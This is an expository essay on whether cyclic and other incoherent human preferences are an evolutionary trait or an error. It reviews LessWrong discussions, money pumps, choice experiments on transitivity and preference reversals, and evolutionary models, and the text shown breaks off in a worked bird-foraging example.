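# Whether incoherent human preferences are a defect to remove or a trait that evolution preserved

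## The argument and the terms it uses

People's preferences sometimes conflict. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently when the same options are worded differently, or want the opposite of what they wanted the day before. Decision theory, the study of how a person's choices should fit together, mostly treats such conflicts as mistakes that clearer thinking would correct. On another view, natural selection keeps human preferences in conflict because people who are never finally satisfied go on working and having children. If that is right, a consistent model of what people value would leave out a trait that is part of being human.

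In a June 2013 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, David Gerard suggested that evolution may maintain contradictory preferences "to keep us working and enhancing our genetic fitness". In that case, human preferences would have to be incoherent to capture human value. He was replying to Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), which attacked coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Gerard ended by asking how one might build a mostly usable extrapolation from inconsistent starting values. A reader named lukstafi answered that people should develop their values at their own pace, within ethical limits, and later added that doing so is an essential part of being a person. Unlike Gerard's comment, this defends changing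 values rather than contradictory ones, since a person whose values change may still be consistent at every moment.

Gerard's comment refers to an earlier one of his, almost certainly in the LessWrong thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping*, which was running by 21 May 2013. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person with what they started with and less money, even though they preferred to make each trade. The person who started the thread reasoned that money pumps should be everywhere, because people demonstrably have circular preferences, but had not found one convincing case after some months of thinking. Perhaps the gains were too small to bother with, or people could spot the trick, or pumping was common but the victims lost labour, time, affection or status instead of cash.

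The earlier comment proposes something like this last possibility. Its writer had "a vague hypothesis" that evolution arrived at cyclic preferences to "keep us working, working, working" to improve our descendants' chances, and that this is what the money pump really is. His only support was an analogy with artificial agents, which often fail by getting stuck, as a creature with cyclic preferences would not.

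The same guess appears in another LessWrong thread, *Against utility functions*, which a user named Qiaochu opened by asking people to stop describing human ethics in those terms. One commenter's "first guess" was that evolution had selected people for circular preferences, which their genes then exploit in order to spread. When pressed, the commenter explained that very few people stop wanting things while still alive and mentally active. The thread contains two similar remarks. None of these comments comes with data or a model, and their agreement counts for little because they come from regulars of a single forum, so the idea needs evidence from elsewhere.

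### Preferences and rankings

A preference here means a disposition to rank or choose one option over another. It is distinct from the pleasure the option gives. A smoker, for example, can prefer the next cigarette to going without and get little pleasure from it. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. The numbers only record the ranking and need not measure happiness or any other mental state.

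When the options are gambles, each outcome gets a number, and the averages of these numbers, weighted by probability, must rank the gambles in the person's order of preference. One participant in *Against utility functions* gives the standard example. Suppose three gambles each pay either $100 or $10, and somebody prefers a 90% chance of the $100 to an 80% chance, and an 80% chance to a 70% chance. If $100 is assigned the number 1 and $10 the number 0, the gambles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which matches the person's order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy a short list of conditions. These include transitivity and completeness, which requires that for any two gambles the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person can therefore break the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions without having circular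 preferences, for instance by having no view about some pairs.

Incoherence here means any failure of a person's preferences to fit one stable ranking. The term is broad, and Gerard's argument draws on at least four different things, one of which is not really incoherence.

The clearest case of incoherent preferences is a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. This is the strongest violation of transitivity.

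People's preferences can also reverse when the question is asked differently. A woman comparing two jobs side by side picks the first, but when asked what salary would make her give up each one, she names a higher figure for the second. Preferences can also depend on the other options available. The leading example in *Information, evolution and utility*, by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), is that how much people want a thing often depends on tempting alternatives that they do not choose.

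Reversals over time are harder to identify than they look. A contributor to the money-pump thread knew of a man who would buy a games console, realise that he could not pay the rent, sell the console at a loss, and do much the same again a few months later. His preference seems to reverse. By contrast, someone who wants an orange after eating an apple, and an apple after eating an orange, has a state-dependent preference, a ranking that changes with the chooser's condition and may be perfectly consistent once the condition is stated. It is less clear how to classify a man who longs for a relationship whenever he is single and for freedom whenever he is attached. In *Against utility functions* one commenter proposed that his preferences are in conflict if he would gladly take a pill that stopped the switching. Another replied that the pill would leave him either single for good or tied for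 good to his present partner, and that he might sensibly refuse it. The first commenter thought that the man wants both intimacy and freedom all along and notices only whichever he lacks, which would mean that his underlying wants never reverse.

Finally, people want things that do not satisfy them for long. The LessWrong post *Ethics is not geometry* mentions lottery winners whose great happiness is only temporary, and argues that this fading is a heuristic that helps people achieve their preferences, not a bias. Either way, fading pleasure is compatible with a consistent ranking. A man might prefer two rooms to one, three to two, and so on without limit, yet be disappointed by each new room within a month. His preferences still contain no cycle, and the number of rooms can serve as their utility function.

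The commenter defended circular preferences by observing that desire does not end, which conflates "circular" with "never satisfied." If endless wanting keeps people working, selection could have produced it without making their preferences inconsistent.

### A money pump worked through

The post *Money pumping* describes how a money pump works. Someone proposes a series of trades that brings you back to where you started, and you regard each trade as an improvement or at least as no loss. If you see even one of them as an improvement, the proposer can charge you a little for it.

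Ana is comparing three holiday tickets: A for the coast, B for the mountains and C for a city. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in each case she would pay a dollar to swap for the ticket she prefers. She has ticket C and 100 dollars.

1. A dealer offers B in exchange for C and 1 dollar. She prefers B to C, so she accepts, and has B and 99 dollars.
2. He offers A in exchange for B and 1 dollar. She accepts, and has A and 98 dollars.
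3. He offers C in exchange for A and 1 dollar. She accepts, and has C and 97 dollars.

Ana has her original ticket and is 3 dollars poorer. Nothing else about her has changed, so the dealer can begin again, and thirty more rounds would cost her another 90 dollars.

No utility function fits her preferences. Write u(A), u(B) and u(C) for the three numbers. Her preferences require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). The first two together give u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third. Another way to see it is to add up the gains she expects from the three swaps:

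[u(B) − u(C)] + [u(A) − u(B)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0

All three brackets would have to be positive, so their sum would be positive too. But each number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever the numbers are.

The example depends on Ana not travelling between swaps. If she spends a week in the mountains, comes home and then fancies the coast, she has bought holidays at a dollar each, and nobody has pumped her. It also depends on her not catching on. Several people in the money-pumping thread thought that real victims would notice after a round or two and change their preferences, which would explain why examples are so scarce. (Whether being open to such losses proves a person irrational is a further question, and philosophers dispute it.)

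A test of whether people have cyclic preferences has to settle what counts as the same option before anyone looks at the choices. A habitual gambler, for example, prefers keeping his money to losing it, but also prefers a losing bet to no bet. One participant called this incoherent. Another said that the gambler values excitement as well as money, and pays for it as other people pay for the cinema. That may well be true of many gamblers, but the same reasoning would make Ana's circle disappear too, since she could be said to enjoy swapping tickets. As someone in the thread complained, you can always redefine pumping as non-pumping by saying that the victim enjoys it.

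The claim that genes pump us is a metaphor in which the fee is effort and the takings are descendants. Literally, it means that people whose wants kept them busy left more offspring than people whose wants did not. But a pump in the strict sense returns its victim to the starting point with less, counting intangible goods as well as money. A couple who have worked hard for thirty years and have a house and two children they love have not been pumped in this sense, because they got something for their effort.

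### The argument in four steps

With these distinctions in place, one can set out Gerard's argument as follows.

1. Human preferences are incoherent.
2. Natural selection maintains this incoherence, because it makes people work more and have more children.
3. What selection maintains in this way is part of human value.
4. So a coherent model of human preferences misses part of human value.

Choice experiments provide evidence about the first step of the argument. They can show how often people's choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), how often they only change with how the question is asked, and how much of the apparent inconsistency comes from carelessness.

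The second step is a causal claim, so it needs more evidence than the fact that incoherence is common. Selection may simply have been too weak to remove incoherence, or incoherence may be a side effect of a brain that decides quickly. Evolutionary models can show whether selection could favour inconsistent choosers at all, and Samuelson and Swinkels are among those who think that evolution might optimally produce motives that look dysfunctional. But a model in which inconsistency is an advantage because information is scarce would not support Gerard, who argues that dissatisfied people work harder and have more children. If animal experiments show that other species also choose inconsistently, then human striving is probably not the original explanation. Research on happiness bears on whether satisfaction fades as Gerard's argument requires. Surveys and natural experiments can test whether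 dissatisfied people do work more and have larger families, though results from a modern economy are indirect evidence about the conditions in which humans evolved.

The conclusion depends on what "model" means. A list that reads "Ana prefers A to B, B to C and C to A" describes her circular preferences exactly, without contradicting itself, so an incoherent person can have a coherent description. But no utility function can reproduce all her choices, and step 4 is best read as a claim about models that use one. Formal work on representing one person's values, and on combining the values of many, shows how much such a model has to discard and whether there are workable alternatives.

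The argument also holds only if "incoherence" means the same thing throughout. It would fail if the experiments mostly found preferences that reversed when the question was asked differently, the trait that makes people work were fading satisfaction, and only cyclic preferences ruled out a utility function. Each step could then contain some truth, but the conclusion would still not follow.

### Two senses of "feature"

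That leaves step 3, which no experiment alone could settle. Programmers distinguish a bug, a fault in the software, from a feature, something that is there for a purpose. Applied to human preferences, "feature" can mean a trait that is useful to the genes, in that it raises fitness (a person's expected contribution to later generations), or a trait that is good for the person who has it. Step 2 is about usefulness to the genes, but step 3 needs the trait to be good for the person, or at least something the person values.

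Evolutionary fitness and a person's well-being often diverge. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) points out that people find sex pleasurable whether or not it will lead to reproduction, and that they have no instinctive revulsion against condoms. The pleasure evolved because it raised fitness, but people happily pursue it in ways that do nothing for fitness. Conversely, persistent envy of one's neighbours might raise a person's income and number of children while making every year of that person's life worse.

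Gerard's comparison to a money pump creates a difficulty for him, because the victim of a money pump loses by it. If circular preferences convert people's effort into copies of their genes, people seem to have a reason to want to be rid of them, just as Ana would want to be rid of hers once she saw how much money she had lost.

A defender could answer that many people are glad of their restlessness and would not take a pill to cure it. That may be true, but then the restlessness is part of their values because they endorse it, whether evolution preserved it or it arose by accident.

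Endorsement has its own problem, however, because people can judge their goals only by other goals. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the Robot's Rebellion* (2018), a reader's notes on Keith Stanovich's book about the conflict between genetic and personal interests, concludes from the book that showing a goal to be adaptive does not show it to be rational, and that people have to judge the goals themselves. The goals they would judge by are numerous, often in conflict, and directed at different timescales. The book recommends "rational integration" of all these goals, but the note-taker could not work out what that means. Judging goals this way is especially hard for someone with incoherent preferences, since the preferences that approve of the incoherence and those that object to it may both be their own.

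## Choice experiments on how inconsistent people are

Step 1 of the argument claims that people's preferences are incoherent. Unless that is true, it doesn't matter whether people would keep their incoherence after thinking about it. Psychologists and economists have tested step 1 since the early 1950s, usually by offering people two options at a time and checking whether their choices fit a single ranking.

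### Spouses and gambles

The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. He described them roughly as follows.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X is ahead of Y on intelligence and money, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and money. A student who always picks the partner who is ahead on most criteria therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Majority votes in elections sometimes form the same kind of cycle, even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

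Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this circle. That is 27%, close to the 25% expected if everyone had tossed coins, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. But coin tosses would have produced cycles in both directions, and all 17 ran in the direction that a majority of the criteria predicts. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately. His experiment supports a weaker claim, because the other 45 students' answers fit a ranking, and because each student answered each question only once, so we can't tell whether their preferences were settled or passing.

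In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles of preference that people would repeat. He started from a rule that a sensible person might well use. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience, but she knows test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores are within three points of each other, she hires the more experienced one. Suppose Alice scores 120 and has six years' experience, Beth scores 122 and has four, and Carol scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, because the scores in each pair are too close to matter. But Carol scores four points higher than Alice, so the employer prefers Carol to Alice.

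To find out whether people choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles in which the prize falls a little as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected that when two gambles were neighbours in the list, people would overlook the difference of one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning and choose the bigger prize, but that when the gambles were far apart, they would choose the better chance. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and he kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of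 them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers.

The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles like this in their majority choices, and in five cases the departure from transitivity was statistically significant by Tversky's test (p < 0.05). None of the participants seems to have suspected this, and when Tversky explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

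In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected the students likely to be inconsistent, 15 out of 36, and tailored the applicants' scores to the size of gap each student tended to ignore. About 31% of the possible triples of applicants formed cycles, compared with the roughly 20% he would have expected from people with transitive but wavering preferences.

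These figures don't measure how common cycles are, because Tversky selected both the people and the options. He said he was asking whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. Small changes to the gambles also changed the results. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

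He did think that such cycles occur outside the laboratory, and illustrated this with a plausible story rather than data. A man means to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering for another $78, which seems negligible beside the price of the car, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64. Further extras bring the price to $2,593, and the man realises that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras, although each seemed worth having.

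### Rankings that shift

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. Tversky handled this by counting someone as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half of the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a person chooses A over B and B over C at least half of the time each, they also choose A over C at least half of the time.

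But a person can fail this condition without ever having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his adviser on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and each time offers her a choice of two places from the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B in 20 cases out of 30, B over C in 20 out of 30, and C over A in 20 out of 30, so he begins to doubt that she is rational. In fact she always chooses the place nearer to where she has just been teaching. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Two of the three orders have A ahead of B, two have B ahead of C, and two have C ahead of A. Her preference is state-dependent, and her ranking is transitive on each day.

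A better test has to allow for people like the adviser. Suppose that someone's ranking may change from moment to moment, in any way at all, but is always transitive. Whenever they rank C above A, they cannot also rank A above B and B above C, so at most two of these three comparisons can hold at once. If P(A,B) is the share of occasions on which the person chooses A over B, the three shares going round the circle can therefore never add up to more than two:

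P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser just satisfies it, because 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 is exactly 2. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. His shares add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them. He still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, since he chooses A over C 70% of the time, and he seems much more sensible than the first adviser. To be consistent with his other choices, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

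Regenwetter and his co-authors applied this test to Tversky's eight participants. Six violated the triangle inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could readily explain. Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, so a single failure is weak evidence against transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues also recount that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one participant's departure from weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one. Few people noticed, and by a conservative count, 110 later studies cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

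They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without preselecting participants. Each student made 818 choices, some between modern versions of Tversky's gambles, some between gambles with equal average payments, and some between chances to win non-cash prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student broke the triangle inequality significantly with both kinds of cash gamble, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes. Two of the 54 tests therefore failed, and chance alone would produce two or three failures. The test was fairly sensitive, since in simulations it caught about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that break the inequality.

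This experiment also shows why counting cycles is a bad way to measure incoherence. One student's choices among the updated Tversky gambles contained 42 cyclic triples but fitted the model of shifting transitive rankings perfectly, while another's contained 29 and did not fit it at all. Part of the difficulty is that most of these experiments do not let people say they have no preference. Someone who does not care which of two similar gambles they get must pick one anyway, and enough arbitrary picks will eventually produce a cycle.

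However, a person's choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even if her preferences are not transitive. Imagine a third adviser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at once, but is distracted a third of the time and names the wrong place. She would make each choice as often as the first adviser does. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might account for their data. They prefer the transitive explanation because it is simpler and allows fewer patterns of choice. This is reasonable, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that people have cyclic preferences, and the question is whether later experiments have met it.

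### Stronger evidence for cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, thought that earlier researchers had found few cycles because they had no good way of choosing the options. They took their own options from a mathematical puzzle. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always pays $3 million. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A pays more than B two times out of three, and B pays more than C two times out of three. But C pays more than A five times out of nine, because it does so whenever it pays $5 million (1/3) and when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). A broker whose bonus depends on beating one rival portfolio should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

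Few people care only about which of two lotteries is more likely to win, so the two economists used the puzzle as a guide and adjusted the payments by judgement. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries, including one ordinary set for comparison. Every student chose between each pair twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money. The following set was the most successful.

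| Lottery | Three equally likely payments | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

The most common set of answers was to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. People might choose Y's certain £10 over X to avoid ending up with £3, but give up that £10 for Z's chance of winning £27. They might then prefer X to Z because X probably pays £15 and Z probably pays £5.

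Students produced cycles about 59% of the time with this set of lotteries. The average across the ten specially designed sets was 26.5%, and the rate in the ordinary set was 6%. Here too, the rate depended heavily on the exact payments, falling from 59% to 21% when the experimenters raised X's lowest payment to £5 and changed Z's payments to £30, £3 and £3.

Shifting transitive rankings can hardly explain the 59%. If a person like the adviser draws a fresh ranking for every choice, the chance of going round the circle in one direction is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, and the chance of going round the other way is 1/27. The total is one third, and no other mixture of transitive rankings gives a higher chance of a cycle. Careless people should also rarely repeat a cycle. Yet of the 31 students who gave the same three answers both times for this set, 26 gave a cycle. Over all ten sets, students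 repeated all three of their answers on 366 occasions, and 117 of these were cycles. The students who changed their minds least between the two rounds also had slightly more cycles than the rest, but they should have had fewer if carelessness were the cause.

Butler and Pogrebna added another test, ingenious but less convincing. Anyone who picks Y from all three lotteries must at that moment rank it above both X and Z. So if people's rankings are always transitive, they cannot pick Y from the three more often than they choose it over Z alone. Students chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time but picked Y from the three 48.5% of the time. This shows that something is wrong with the model, but not necessarily that people have cycles. The presence of X might make Y, a guaranteed £10, look more attractive next to Z, and the same experiment gives good evidence that adding a third option changed how people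 ranked the other two. That would still be incoherence in the broad sense, but a different failure from a cycle.

Some doubt also remains about the main result. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) mention a reply by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who argued that people whose rankings shift but are always transitive could produce these choices if they also made mistakes. Mistakes alone can even cause violations of the triangle inequality. Suppose that a man always prefers A to B to C, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B or between B and C, and 25% of the time between A and C. His shares of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25. They add up to 2.15, which is above the inequality's limit of 2, although his preferences are never cyclic.

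To get round this, the three economists looked at how long people take to choose. People generally choose more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value. If errors cause cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice. In data that Clintin Davis-Stober and others published in 2015, participants broke weak stochastic transitivity on about 21% of the possible cycles, and in just over half of these cases every choice was quick, meaning faster than that participant's median. In data from Tobias Kalenscher and others (2010), the figure was about 15% of possible cycles, and 90% of those involved only quick choices. In both experiments, roughly one possible cycle in eight is hard to attribute to noise.

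Their formal method makes this precise. Let D stand for how strongly a person leans towards x over y at a given moment. D is positive when they choose x, negative when they choose y, and further from zero when they choose faster. It goes up and down, and the person's underlying preference is its average. The method compares how often the person chooses x within one second and how often they choose y within one second, then does the same for two seconds, and so on for every time limit. If x is never behind, then for every strength s the person leans towards x by more than s at least as often as they lean towards y by more than s. The average of D is

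∫ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds, taken over all s from zero upwards,

and if the bracket is never negative, neither is the average. So the person prefers x, or is at worst indifferent, whatever the pattern of their errors.

If this method finds a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, with at least one of them strict, no utility function can explain the three preferences together. The average leanings of someone with a utility function must add up to zero around the circle, for the same reason as with Ana's holiday tickets. This holds even if the person makes errors that average out to zero or their rankings shift. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a substantial share of the apparent violations in both sets of data remain violations under this stricter test, and they consider the debate settled.

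That is perhaps too strong, since the method assumes that people choose fastest when they most strongly prefer one option. Someone who follows a rule of thumb, such as picking the bigger prize whenever two chances look alike, will also answer fast because the rule is easy to apply, even if they hardly care which gamble they get. Tversky considered his participants' rule an approximation that usually leads people to what they truly prefer, and pointed out that he had designed the gambles to exploit it. Whether such a person has a cyclic preference, or a transitive one and a faulty way of getting at it, depends on what "preference" means. If it means a disposition to choose, as it does here, the person's preference is cyclic.

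So some people do have cyclic preferences, at least in this sense. The cycles appear mainly when researchers design the options to produce them, and they can disappear when an amount changes by a few pounds. In the two data sets with response times, the most frequent cycles occur when a person repeatedly gives up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepts a much lower chance of winning to get all the money back at once. This supports step 1, but it does not resemble the restlessness that Gerard had in mind. The people in these experiments make inconsistent choices because they compare options one feature at a time, not because they are striving for more than they have.

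### Preference reversals and trading against them

Another kind of incoherence, the preference reversal between choosing and pricing, is easier to produce. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. One gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both were worth about $3.85 on average. Many people preferred to play the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

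*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) explains how a trader could take advantage of this. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but sets her lowest selling price at $3 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot.

1. The trader sells her the long shot for $5.
2. He offers to swap it for the safe bet. She prefers the safe bet, so she accepts.
3. He buys the safe bet from her for $3.

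She has no bets and is $2 poorer. (This assumes she would pay as much for a bet as she would ask for it, which people often won't.) If her choices and prices stay the same, the trader can start again.

A few experimenters have traded against people to exploit their preference reversals. The earliest such study that Arkes and colleagues found was by the accounting researchers Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien in 1985. Trading cut the average amount that each reversal cost participants by 39%, but it did not make reversals, which were already uncommon, any rarer. In a study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990), trading made reversals much rarer. Participants who went through at most two rounds of trading made 39 reversals between them beforehand and five afterwards. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades.

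Later studies had similar results. In a 2003 study by Todd Cherry and two co-authors, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading, and was below 5% after the ninth. In 2007 Cherry and Jason Shogren found that all but two of 54 participants had stopped making reversals after three rounds.

The losses seem to be the main reason reversals become less frequent, since practice alone has less reliable effects. In 2010, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had people go through six contests between such bets for real money, without anyone trading against them, and reversals did not become less frequent. In another experiment, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but produced more of the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet.

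The participants soon stopped losing money, but it is not clear what they learned. They may have worked out what the bets were worth to them, so that their choices and prices ranked the bets the same way. Or they may only have learned not to name a high price for a long shot when a trader could take advantage of it.

This is a problem for the idea that circular preferences act as a pump, extracting effort from people for the benefit of their genes. In the laboratory, most people stop trading in a circle after a few rounds, so a pump that ran for a lifetime would have to be much harder to notice. A defender could reply that life is less transparent than an experiment with three trades in a row. Tversky gives a reason to take this seriously. People usually make decisions in sequence and drop the options they have rejected, so someone who has chosen Y over X, and then Z over Y, may never compare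 Z with X. But without that comparison they don't complete the circle, so a trader cannot take their money.

### Whether incoherence is costly

Arkes and colleagues looked more broadly for evidence that incoherence harms people, as researchers often assume, and found little. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity showed a person repeatedly losing money because of cyclic choices between three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only the four described above tested whether reversals left people worse off. On the effects of wording, they found little more than a few negotiation exercises in which the outcome could affect business students' grades.

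They also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers who study judgement and decision-making, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate in their beliefs. Respondents suggested ten studies. Only one of these seemed relevant and was new to them, and it involved imaginary bets.

There is some evidence that incoherence can be profitable. In a 2011 experiment by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, more than 800 people worked through 72 problems. Those who made choices that were inconsistent over time and broke the rules of expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

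The three psychologists add that the lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless. Hardly anyone has looked, perhaps because the harm seemed obvious, and those who found nothing may have had trouble publishing it. The searches also used keywords, so they could easily miss a study that measured consistency and wealth without mentioning money pumps.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave more than 1,000 Dutch adults a series of budgets to divide between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between problems. If someone picks one division when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for it, and a person is inconsistent when these revealed preferences form a cycle. The economists gave each participant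 a consistency score, with higher scores for choices that were closer to being free of cycles. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education.

This result counts against the view that incoherence is harmless, because it comes from people's actual savings rather than a laboratory game. But it does not show that cycles make people poor. Nobody traded against the participants, and the carefulness that leads someone to choose consistently between two accounts may also lead them to pay their bills on time and compare mortgages.

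The finding that less consistent people had accumulated less wealth is also weak evidence against Gerard's argument. If cyclic preferences kept people working, we would expect less consistent people to have accumulated more, other things being equal. But they might have worked just as hard and spent it all. Wealth is also a poor substitute for number of children, which is what natural selection would have acted on.

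### What people do when they see the inconsistency

Most of Tversky's participants did not stand by their intransitive choices when somebody pointed them out, though one might expect them to if incoherence were part of what people value. Nearly all of them said in interviews that people are and should be transitive. Some refused to believe that their own choices were not, and asked to see the record. One man who had seen his results said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky also cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon of business executives, who tended to make their choices transitive once they saw the problem.

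It is hard to know how much to read into this, because a student whose professor has just shown him that his answers go round in a circle may feel that he has failed a test and change them for that reason. The man who thought he had made a mistake was less sure once Tversky explained that the rule of ignoring small differences might have produced it. He called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably made some decisions that way. He accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it, and had not noticed that they conflict.

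The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck designed a fairer test in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly. The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them. Since the participants had picked the rules themselves and were free to drop them, it is harder to explain these revisions as a wish to please the experimenter.

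For people like these, cyclic preferences between lotteries are mistakes by their own standards. Researchers have found cycles mostly in small choices of this kind, and the people who make them are often happy to correct them. Someone who defends incoherence as part of human value can reply that lotteries worth a few pounds are not central to anyone's life, and may be right that people might feel differently about a conflict between, say, ambition and family.

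## Evolutionary models of inconsistent choice

The second step in Gerard's argument is that natural selection maintains inconsistent preferences because they make people work more and have more children. On the face of it, selection should remove them. A bird that flies from the hedge to the orchard, then to the meadow, then back to the hedge has used energy and is back where it started. A rival that stayed in the hedge and ate would probably raise more chicks.

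Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, give a more general reason to expect consistency. Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, and a rational chooser picks whatever has the highest utility, so we might expect evolved animals to choose as if fitness were their utility function. Such animals would never have cyclic preferences, because no utility function can represent a cycle. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, report that male fruit flies, for example, rank females transitively and father more offspring as a result.

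Even so, researchers have built several models in which an animal's best available strategy violates transitivity. Huneman and Martens distinguish two ways that selection can favour inconsistency. It does so directly if the inconsistent choices themselves raise fitness, and indirectly if they are a by-product of something else that raises fitness, such as a quick rule that usually works. The models help Gerard only if they show direct selection, because he thinks that the inconsistency itself keeps people busy.

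### An unused option as insurance

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, model an animal that maximises its chance of surviving the winter and whose best choice at any moment depends on its energy reserves. They compare environments that each offer two options, and show that an animal choosing perfectly in all of them can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This happens because an option the animal rejects now can still insure it against a run of bad luck later.

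A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how insurance can produce a cycle. A small bird has two days of winter left and can feed in three places.

| Place | Chance that a hawk kills the bird | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 10% | always an ordinary meal |
| Thicket | none | an ordinary meal half of the time |
| Garden | 8% | always a large meal |

If the bird eats today, it can hide tomorrow and will live until spring. If it finds nothing today, it will be so weak tomorrow that only a large meal can save it. The bird has the same reserves this morning in each of the following cases.

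1. Only the field and the thicket are open. The field gives the bird a 90% chance of survival. The thicket gives it 50%, because neither place can save it tomorrow if it finds nothing today. It chooses the field.
2. Only the thicket and the garden are open. If the bird goes to the thicket, it has a 50% chance of eating today, and if it finds nothing, it can risk the garden tomorrow. Its chance of survival is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92, or 96%. Going to the garden today gives it 92%. It chooses the thicket.
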